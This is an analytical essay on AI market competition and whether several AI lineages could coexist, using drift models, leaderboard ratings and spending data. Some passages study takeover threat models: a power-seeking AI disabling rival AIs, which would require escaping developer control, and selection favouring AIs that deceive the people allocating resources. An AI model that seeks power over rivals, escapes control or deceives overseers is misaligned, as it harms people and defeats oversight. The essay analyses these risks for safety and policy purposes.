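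Some of these differences are too small to trust. Google's leading score has a margin of error of ±10 points and Meta's has one of ±6, so their ranges overlap slightly. Scores also change after a model's debut. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max entered at 1,496 in early August, according to IT之家, and had dropped to 1,484 by late November.

A high Arena rating may also partly reflect adaptation to Arena. Researchers cited by Stanford HAI argue that developers can test variants of a model on Arena without publishing the results, and that training on votes like Arena's raises a model's score.

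The gaps are wider for more specialised work. On Arena's web development ranking, Anthropic's best model had 1,822 points in late November, Google's 1,769, OpenAI's 1,764 and Alibaba's 1,752. Anthropic's model should therefore beat the other three in 58 to 60 percent of comparisons. DeepSeek's best had 1,659, so it should lose to Anthropic's 72 percent of the time.

Arena scores agents, which carry out longer tasks, by signals such as whether users download the resulting files or complain. Anthropic's best model scored 27 percent and Google's 18 percent. IT之家 reports 14 percent for OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra and 7 percent for Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. The spread is far larger than the leader's margin of error of about 3 points, though these percentages are not win rates.

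### A small gap in votes is a large advantage

Neutral theory's standard for near-equality is much stricter than a win rate of 53 percent. A gap of 22 points gives the better model about that win rate, or 1.135 votes won for each one lost. If customers' choices followed the same odds, its selection coefficient, s, would be 13.5 percent. The better lineage would then go from 10 to 90 percent of the market in about 35 generations, or three years if customers chose monthly.

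With 1,000 independent places, two models would be effectively neutral (Ns below about 1) only if their ratings differed by less than 0.2 points. Even with 20 places, the difference would have to be below about 8 points.

Arena could not confirm such a close match. The most precise score among its top ten models has a margin of error of 3 points after 84,000 votes. This margin shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of votes, so reducing it to 0.17 points would take about 25 million votes for that one model. Arena has collected 9.2 million votes across all 427 models in its text ranking.

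Real customers may respond more or less strongly to a difference between models than a single vote suggests. A company that ran 100 blind comparisons between models 22 points apart, and bought whichever won more of them, would choose the better one about 74 percent of the time. A company that never compared them would give the better model no advantage.

### What the ratings leave out

Price alone can make two similarly rated models very different products. On Arena's text ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 is only 4 points ahead of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its median cost per task is $0.24, compared with about $0.01 for Gemini. A customer with millions of simple requests would have little reason to pay the difference.

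Speed can matter as much. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks the model first of 74 on its intelligence index, with a score of 65 against a median of 40. It takes 44 minutes per task and, at $26.54 per task, is the most expensive of the 73 models with cost data. Someone waiting for an answer might well prefer a weaker, faster model.

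Different tests also have different winners. Google leads Arena's text ranking and Anthropic leads the intelligence index, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, in fields from chip design to law, described in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). The paper nevertheless calls the model bad at software engineering, so the overall winner would be a poor choice for a buyer who mainly needs software.

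Distribution limits which models a customer can easily choose. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models were available from only one host, and that Google's Gemini models were sold only through Google. Until late 2025, Microsoft's Azure cloud service offered OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's, so OpenAI could win Azure's customers without having to compete with Anthropic there.

Existing customers may also favour their current supplier. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an experiment that turned some ordinary conversations into comparisons between two models. Voters favoured models from the developer whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrects its ratings for this, but nothing corrects for it in a market. If every lineage benefited equally, this would mainly lengthen a generation, as switching costs would.

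Stanford HAI expects cost, speed, reliability and suitability for particular fields to matter more as models' capabilities converge. Equal ratings would then be an even poorer guide to market share. The models would be functionally equivalent only if these differences cancelled out for the average customer, and the ratings provide no evidence that they do.

### How buyers react to new models

Demirer and colleagues found rapid turnover in model use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for software developers. A leading model typically kept first place for only a few months. None of the ten most used models in December 2025 had been released by February 2025. Those ten had about 30 percent of usage in September and about 60 percent in December.

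Much of this turnover happened within lineages. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost little, so most of the use that Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost was never open to other lineages.

The leading developer on OpenRouter also changed during 2025, with Anthropic, Google and xAI each having the largest share of usage at some point. Yet the leader always had roughly 25 to 50 percent and the runner-up 15 to 30 percent. Neutral theory predicts a stable distribution with changing leaders, but rivals that overtake one another with each release would produce the same pattern. The big shifts followed major releases, which favours the second explanation.

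New models can also gain users without taking them from other models. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied three releases on OpenRouter between January and April 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly became more popular than several comparable models, but none of them lost users at the same time. The market was growing fast enough that one lineage could gain users while its rivals lost only market share.

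In all three cases, use of the new model jumped and then levelled off within a few weeks, although Gemini 2.5 Pro kept growing at a slower rate. This is hard to explain if customers were only copying one another, because copying would make a better lineage grow by a similar proportion in each generation until it had nearly taken over. The jump and plateau suggest that buyers tested the model themselves, and that those whose needs it suited switched at once.

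If so, a lineage with a modest advantage might win a limited group of customers instead of the whole market. Fradkin's data fit this idea. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more users than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it cost more ($3 versus $1.25 per million input tokens) and scored lower on a programming benchmark (60 versus 73 percent). Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities that benchmarks miss, or a stronger brand, or better integration with programming tools.

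Customers' needs vary. In late 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, OpenRouter users paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search engine rankings and $0.17 for translation. Google's models led in just over half of the categories of use. Programmers had mostly preferred Anthropic's models until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1.

Each category was also more concentrated than the market as a whole. Two randomly chosen tokens came from the same developer nearly 80 percent of the time in translation, and 30 to 50 percent of the time in programming, health and marketing. Part of the market's diversity therefore comes from different developers leading in different kinds of work. The large differences in what customers pay suggest that real niches exist, although drift in separate markets could also produce different leaders.

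### Price and the use of several models

Many companies host the same open models at different prices, which let Demirer and colleagues measure how buyers respond to price when products are nearly identical. They found that a host that raised its price by 1 percent lost about 1.1 percent of its usage. By that estimate, a 10 percent price cut would raise usage by only about 12 percent. If buyers saw two hosts as identical and always compared prices, the cheaper one would take nearly all the usage.

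The estimate measures short-run competition between hosts, and customers might respond differently to price differences between developers. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for some requests. Still, if buyers don't switch in large numbers to the cheapest copy of the same model, a small advantage may not be enough for a lineage to take over.

In *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, Costa (2026) cites a January 2026 survey of 100 very large companies, 81 percent of which were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68 percent in mid-2025. Costa concludes that companies treat the models as complements with different strengths and will probably continue to.

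Most Azure customers that used at least two models in June 2025 still gave more than 90 percent of their usage to one. Demirer and colleagues read this as experimentation. Azure mainly offered OpenAI's models at the time, so these customers were often choosing within one lineage. A company may therefore still have room for only one lineage as its main supplier, even if rival lineages keep small contracts.

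### The variance test on business spending

The variance test needs market shares at two dates. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) reports them for companies' spending on connecting their own software to AI models. In a year, Anthropic's share of this spending rose from 40 to 55 percent and OpenAI's from 27 to 31 percent, while Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent.

Under Moran's rules, a share x has a typical squared change of 2x(1 − x)t/N after t generations. Setting this equal to the observed change and solving for N gives the number of independent choices that drift would need. If a generation lasts one year, Anthropic's gain of 15 points gives

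N = 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / 0.15² = 0.48 / 0.0225 ≈ 21

Google's loss of 12 points gives an effective size of 2 × 0.21 × 0.79 / 0.12², or about 23. OpenAI's smaller change gives about 250. All the changes combined, including the other developers' fall from 12 to 5 percent, give about 35. With more than about 90 independent choices, changes this large would happen less than one time in twenty.

A shorter generation gives drift more opportunities to act within the year, so it allows more choosers.

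| Length of a generation | Effective size from Anthropic's change | From Google's change | From OpenAI's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 260 | 280 | 3,000 |
| Three months | 85 | 92 | 990 |
| One year | 21 | 23 | 250 |
| Three years | 7 | 8 | 82 |

Under the Wright–Fisher convention, all these numbers would be half as large.

It is hard to say which row is right. Costa reports that only 11 percent of business teams changed provider in the year to late 2025. If teams that reconsidered had chosen in proportion to the 2025 shares, about 28 percent of them would have chosen the same developer again. That implies about 15 percent of teams reconsidered during the year, so a generation would last about six and a half years. Drift would then need an effective size of only three or four, which is implausibly small for a whole market.

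But the market was also growing fast. Menlo Ventures estimates that total business spending on using AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year, so at least four fifths of the 2026 spending was new. If spending through software connections grew at the same rate and no developer's revenue fell, Google would have won only about 6 percent of the new spending, despite starting with 21 percent of the market. Its revenue from these connections would still have more than doubled.

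Much of the new spending may have come from existing customers using the same models more. Developers whose existing customers increased their spending fastest would then gain share, even if nobody switched.

### How far to trust the shares

Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in reporting that Anthropic is ahead. Its 2025 report relied on a survey of about 500 American decision-makers. Costa compares this survey with one by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, which found in January 2026 that 78 percent of large companies regularly used OpenAI's models and 44 percent regularly used Anthropic's. The surveys measure different things, but each favours the developer its publisher has invested in.

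Payment records avoid some of these problems. The payments company Ramp tracks what its business customers buy. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 44.8 percent of these customers paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. Since 56.8 percent paid for any AI, at least half of the companies that paid for AI must have bought from both.

Anthropic's lead is much smaller here. It has 1.1 customers for every OpenAI customer, while in Menlo's figures it receives $1.80 for every dollar OpenAI receives. Which company is gaining also depends on the measure. In October, the share of companies paying Anthropic rose while OpenAI's stayed flat, but spending on tokens grew 2.1 percent for OpenAI and only 0.5 percent for Anthropic.

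Kharazian also finds that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. A random sample of 500 such businesses would include only about five from that top 1 percent. If a survey measured spending from such a sample, its estimates could swing widely from year to year because it had reached different large customers. The low effective size in the variance test might then result more from the survey's sampling than from changes in the market.

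### Who gained on whom

If one developer had a constant advantage over another, the ratio between their shares would change by the same factor every year. Costa gives Menlo's earlier figures, which can be used to check this. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's share rose from 12 to 40 percent and Google's from 7 to 21 percent, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 percent.

Google's share was therefore 0.14 times OpenAI's in 2023 and 0.78 times in 2025. This ratio rose 5.6-fold in two years, or about 2.4-fold per year, then fell to 0.29 by 2026. The table gives the yearly change in the ratio for each pair of developers, which is the advantage one would have needed over the other.

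| Pair | 2023 to 2025, per year | 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic relative to OpenAI | +148% | +20% |
| Google relative to OpenAI | +136% | −63% |
| Anthropic relative to Google | +5% | +221% |

Google gained rapidly on OpenAI for two years and then lost more than half of its relative position in one year. A constant advantage for either developer cannot explain both changes. Anthropic gained on both rivals in both periods, but by very different amounts.

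These changes are large compared with those in the random walk of a changing lead. The typical yearly swing in the log ratio is between 0.8 and 1.1. This estimate is very rough because it uses only two observations per pair, and any errors in the surveys inflate it.

Arena's text ratings also did not predict whether Google or OpenAI would gain share relative to the other. In March 2026, Google's best model was rated 13 points above OpenAI's, but Google's share fell relative to OpenAI's over the year as a whole.

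### Real advantage, changing advantage or few choosers

An advantage that passes from one model to another explains these records better than a lasting advantage or random drift among a few choosers, though all three may play a part.

Anthropic has the strongest case for a lasting advantage. Its share rose from 12 to 24, 40 and then 55 percent over three years. A neutral lineage's expected share never changes, so one that starts at 12 percent has at most a 22 percent chance of ever reaching 55 percent by drift. That limit holds for any number of choosers, and a rise this large in three years would be much less likely if there were many of them.

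Anthropic's models also lead the rankings for the kind of work companies pay most for. Engineering teams account for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and Anthropic is first on Arena's rankings for web development and agents. But a real advantage in programming may not last. Programmers on OpenRouter moved to xAI's model soon after its release in 2025, and Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI in Menlo's figures shrank considerably in the latest year.

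Google's reversal is the clearest sign of an advantage that shifts between developers, and SpaceXAI's rise may be another. The share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in October 2026, which Kharazian attributes to a strong programming product and a popular consumer agent. If each of the more than 70,000 companies in Ramp's data made an independent neutral choice every month, a share of 4.1 percent would typically move by about 0.1 points. The actual change was about twenty times that. A few big spenders can't explain it either, since this measure counts every company equally.

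Having few choosers could still account for some of the swings in spending. Costa lists single decisions that cover many users, such as the consulting firm Deloitte's choice of Anthropic's models for 470,000 employees. The American government also signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within fifteen days in August 2025, although these let each agency choose any or all of the three companies.

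Ramp's figures allow a rough estimate of the effective size. If 700 of 70,000 companies provided 80 percent of revenue in equal parts, and all 70,000 chose independently, it would be about 1,100. That is about four times the 260 to 280 that drift would require if companies chose monthly, and about fifty times what it would require if they chose yearly. Large differences in size among the 700 could lower the effective size to the monthly figure, but reaching the yearly figure would require most of them to choose together in a few blocs.

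Kharazian describes the top spenders as highly correlated, since most are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. If these companies copy one another's choices, fewer of them choose independently and the market drifts faster. But if they all switch because a new model is better at programming, they are responding to a real advantage, and the low effective size isn't evidence of chance. Yearly market shares can't distinguish copying from a shared response to a better model, but records of when each large customer switched and what it tested beforehand could.

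## How long several AI systems could coexist on this account

Near-equal AI lineages could share a market for decades, going by the earlier calculations, but only under conditions that go well beyond similar test scores. The argument that several comparable AI powers could last a long time has four premises:

1. Rivals stay close, so no lineage has a large advantage over the next best.
2. No advantage compounds, so being ahead this year does not put a lineage further ahead next year.
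3. Places turn over slowly, because customers or chips are seldom open to a different lineage.
4. Nobody removes a rival by force or merger, so lineages lose places only through competition.

If all four hold, rivals coexist until one slowly displaces the others. A lineage with a constant 3 percent advantage needs about 12 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of a large market if customers choose monthly, and about 150 years if they choose yearly. Lineages can therefore coexist this long without being neutral, as long as they are nearly equal.

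People who expect many AI powers argue that rivals will stay closely matched, that self-improvement will be too slow for a small lead to keep growing, and that a leader could not defeat the others. Their case hardly depends on slow turnover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers who call this question "the polarity problem", reject the premise that nobody removes rivals by force. Those who expect AI to speed up AI research mostly reject the premise that no advantage compounds. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a reason to doubt that closely matched rivals will stay that way.

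Slow turnover gets less attention, but it currently looks doubtful. At least four fifths of business spending on AI in 2026 was new, so most of that money could have gone to any lineage, however loyal existing customers were.

### The case for many AI powers

An AI that was to dominate all others would have to turn a head start of perhaps a few months into power that no rival could match. Its capability would need to double several times before the nearest rival reached the level it started from. Training a successor takes about three to six months, so a leader that is six months ahead can train only one or two successors in that time.

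Physical limits also slow the process. An AI might think of a better algorithm in an afternoon, but somebody still has to train the new model, and chips, power supplies and data centres take months or years to build. Returns also seem to diminish. Each equal reduction in a model's prediction error has required multiplying the training resources, and steady progress has so far relied on very fast growth in inputs. A runaway lead is still possible, particularly if AIs learn to improve themselves without training a new model from scratch.

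Even if the leading AI system could beat any single rival, its rivals could combine against it. Suppose five systems have strength in proportion to their capability, and the leader is six months ahead of four equal rivals. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as strong as each rival, and much weaker than the four combined. If capability doubles every three months, the leader is as strong as the four combined. If it doubles every month, the leader is 16 times as strong as the four combined.

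In ecological terms, a coalition against the largest power would be a stabilizing force, unlike near-equality. But it would work only if the rivals noticed the danger in time and trusted one another. If they bound themselves permanently to a joint body that could stop any challenger, the coalition would nearly meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

### A leader that stops its rivals

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider AIs that plan strategically, seek power and can improve themselves. Such an AI has a reason to disable any rival that might later interfere with its goals. Whether it succeeds depends on three lengths of time: the attack time A that the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack, the defence time D that the rival needs to protect itself, and the lag L between the two. The attack succeeds if

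A < L + D

The time an AI takes to become capable of attacking or defending is assumed to be the same for both AIs, so it does not affect the result. If the lag averages 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, the leader is practically certain to succeed. If the lag averages 15 days and an attack takes 30, the leader's chance of success is about 0.3 percent.

AIs that compete closely in a market may therefore be unevenly matched in a conflict. If one AI is six months behind its rival, any attack by the rival that takes less than six months succeeds, however quickly the slower AI can defend itself. Even two AIs that start on the same day aren't safe from each other if attacks are quicker to prepare than defences. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite work on cybersecurity suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, though defenders may have it when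 both invest heavily.

A takeover is harder when there are more AI systems, because the leader has to defeat every rival. If it had an independent 92 percent chance of defeating each of four rivals, it would defeat all four only 72 percent of the time. Dividing its resources among four attacks would lower its chances further. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend than to attack.

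The result depends heavily on what the AIs want and on whether they can make deals. The model assumes they don't bargain, because the leader could break any promise once it was stronger. If trade between them were valuable enough, or a failed attack damaging enough to the leader, it might prefer to leave its rivals alone. Developers also currently control where their models run, so an attack would require an AI to escape that control, or a company or government to order the attack.

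If the two largest developers merged, the number of lineages could fall in a day without violence, no matter how many customers there were or how evenly matched the models were. None of the displacement formulas account for mergers, so a long transient also depends on competition law or on owners who refuse to sell.

### How a lead could grow

A developer with better models can use them to do AI research faster, so its next model arrives sooner. Whether this makes its lead grow depends on how the lead is measured.

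Suppose each developer's rate of progress depends only on how capable its own models are. A rival six months behind then reaches each level of capability six months after the leader, so the lag stays constant. The gap in capability still grows, because the leader improves more in six months as progress speeds up. The lag grows only if the leader gains something at its rival's expense, for instance by outbidding it for chips, or makes its own methods harder to copy.

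Faster progress shortens displacement even if the lag stays the same. If a six-month lag gives a 3 percent advantage, as in the earlier example, doubling the speed of progress raises the advantage to 6 percent and cuts the time displacement takes from 12 years to six. If the advantage instead starts at 3 percent and doubles every year, displacement takes just over three years.

The advantage could also grow with market share, because a larger lineage earns more money for research. The table compares these possibilities for two lineages in a large market where customers choose monthly. In each case, the leader starts with 60 percent of the market and a 1 percent advantage.

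| How the advantage changes | Advantage when the leader reaches 90 percent | Time to reach 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1% | 15 years |
| Grows in proportion to the leader's margin in market share | 4% | 6.3 years |
| Doubles every year | 12% | 3.5 years |
| Grows with the margin, and also doubles every year | 22% | 2.5 years |

If the advantage depends on market share, chance can also determine which lineage wins. Two equal lineages with equal shares have no advantage over each other, but with 1,000 independent choosers, drift typically moves their shares by about 2 percentage points in a month. The lineage that gets ahead then starts to gain share. Under the rule in the table's second row, a lineage with 51 percent would have an advantage of only 0.1 percent. Because that advantage grows with market share, the lineage would reach 90 percent in about 14 years without further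 drift, compared with 180 years if the advantage stayed at 0.1 percent.

### The pace of AI-driven research

AI has begun to speed up AI research, though it is unclear by how much. The most detailed outside study of one developer is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

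Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the estimate falls to 1.4 times when they include other developers' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

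OpenAI's figures show an even sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) covers 13 OpenAI models and measures their error in predicting the company's own code after pretraining, before any further training. This error, called pretraining loss, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

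That may be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and quickly applied two years' worth of ordinary research and spare computing power. A backlog like this can only be cleared once, so the gain would not compound. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits this explanation.

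Both sets of figures mainly compare a developer with its own past, so they can't show that one developer is increasing its lead over the others. Mowshowitz points out that losses are hard to compare between developers because they depend on the training data and on how each model divides text into tokens.

There is more direct evidence about chips, since any that the leaders buy are unavailable to their rivals. In Patel's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel discuss how Anthropic and OpenAI earn more from each unit of computing power and can therefore outbid everyone else. If they are right, smaller developers will fall further behind, but there would still be two leaders, and this argument gives no reason to favor one over the other.

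Forecasts differ mainly on when AI will take over research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

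Ege Erdil is more sceptical. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will make AI more competent than any human expert, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance of the explosion above 50 percent. These forecasts don't cover how many lineages will survive. An intelligence explosion could still produce several superintelligent systems if all the leading developers accelerated together.

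### Equal today, unequal later

Harris models AI programs that design their own successors. People set each program's fitness, which is the amount of computing power its descendants receive, but they don't control what the program designs. The possible programs form a tree that branches with every generation, and no lineage returns to an earlier design.

A lineage's long-run success in this model depends on its "lineage exponent", which is the geometric mean, over a very long time, of its members' average fitness in each generation. If one lineage has a higher exponent than all its rivals combined, it takes over, even if its first program was no better than theirs.

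For example, suppose two models are equally fit today, but one is slightly better at designing successors, so its lineage's advantage grows by 0.1 percentage points each generation. Starting from half the market, that lineage would reach 90 percent after about 67 generations. With a constant advantage of 0.1 percent, it would take about 2,200 generations. Comparing the two original models' current performance would not reveal the difference in their ability to design successors.

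Equal exponents don't guarantee survival either. In an example from Harris, one lineage has a constant fitness of 1 and another has a fitness of 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. The second lineage's disadvantage shrinks towards zero, so both exponents equal 1. Yet if they start with equal shares, the second has 1 percent of the population by the 99th generation, and its share keeps falling.

The model leaves out drift. It has no finite number of places, and shares follow exactly from fitness and the probabilities of each design, so it can't be used to calculate how long chance would take to eliminate an equal rival. It also leaves out coalitions, communication between AIs and the merging of code from different lineages. Copying would make it harder for one lineage to remain the only one with a better way of designing successors.

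Near-equality could return if fitness has an upper limit. Harris proves that if every program has at least some fixed chance of producing an unchanging copy of itself, almost the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness that any program can reach or approach. If several lineages got close to that level equally fast, they would be nearly equal, and drift could matter again in a real market with a finite number of places.

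### What a long transient would be worth

AI could progress just as quickly if several AI powers coexisted for a long time. Displacement might take 12 years, while all the competitors became superintelligent in the first two. In Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. In that case, slow changes in market share would not give safety researchers extra time.

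How much time is needed to prevent AI risks is also disputed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing progress so that risk prevention can keep up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. By that standard, a three-year transient, as in the faster compounding examples, would be too short even if AI progress stopped during it.

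The other possible benefit is that several AI systems could keep one another in check. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each superintelligent AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. A single AI would then give humanity a 10 percent chance of a good outcome, while in a large population about 10 percent of the AIs would be aligned and could be humanity's allies. They tentatively conclude that many such AIs would be safer than one, unless the AIs fought prolonged wars in which people were collateral damage.

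Having several AIs makes it more likely that at least one is aligned, but this requires them to succeed or fail independently. If five AIs each have an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one is. If all five share the same flaw or the same good design, the chance is still 10 percent. The number of independent cases therefore matters more than the number of AIs, as it does with customers who all follow a single decision. Even if one AI is aligned, it might not be able to restrain the other four.

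Copying keeps developers close, so their lineages coexist longer, but it also makes their near-identical models more likely to share a flaw, which is a serious problem. More varied models could check one another better, although Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that variety might make it harder to align them all with the same method.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists other risks of having a single power and of having many. A single power could fix its values permanently, become corrupt or fail with nobody left to correct it. Fear that one project was about to take over could provoke rivals to strike first. With many powers, dangerous biological and cyber capabilities could spread widely, and each power might act against the common interest because its rivals would gain if it didn't.

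Long competition could also change the models themselves. In Harris's model, evolution can favour deception as well as real usefulness if people decide which programs receive resources and deception makes a program look more useful. A transient of many generations would give this selection more time to act. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgment, though programs might then exploit flaws in the tests.

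### Ways to lengthen it

If large organisations let their departments or employees choose for themselves, chance would have less effect on market shares, and lineages would coexist for longer. The extra time is limited if one lineage is better. Suppose two lineages start with equal shares, one has a constant 10 percent advantage, and customers choose yearly. They coexist for about 13 years on average with 20 independent choosers, 50 years with 1,000 and 120 years with a million. Without the advantage, they would coexist for 690,000 years on average with a million choosers.

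Even the longer coexistence times when one lineage has an advantage are misleading, because the better lineage would typically have 90 percent of either larger market after about 23 years. The better lineage is also more certain to win when there are more choosers. Customers usually want that outcome, but it doesn't preserve a balance of power. Organisations that decentralised their buying would also lose bulk discounts and find security checks harder.

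Open entry lets new developers replace lineages that disappear, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect more AI projects to shorten the lag between leaders and followers. But they admit that more projects would also make it harder to agree never to build power-seeking AIs, and harder to detect and disable dangerous ones. Entrants also have to be close to the frontier to balance the leader. A hundred small developers two years behind would add lineages but do little to restrain the leader.

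*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing the compounding of AI progress by making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that even if this applied to every small improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's own 14-day trial period would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if it continued throughout.

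If every developer had to wait for the same period at the same stage, the time lag between them would not change, because the follower would have to wait too. The gap in capability would still grow more slowly. A common ceiling would do more to bring rivals level, since the leader would have to stop while the others caught up.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures as a step towards shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a proposal under which each developer would promise not to pass a given limit, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. But loss doesn't capture what a model learns in later training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports Anthropic's concern that developers would shift to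 reinforcement learning or use the wait to find better training methods.

A ceiling would also let more developers reach the same dangerous level at about the same time. Anyone outside the agreement could overtake those who kept to it. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, since America's lead is far shorter than the many years a safe slowdown would need.

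It also matters who sets the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company calling for a slowdown is currently in the lead, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Rules that slowed every company equally could preserve the leader's position. If the rules held back only the leader, it would have a strong reason to hide how capable its models were.
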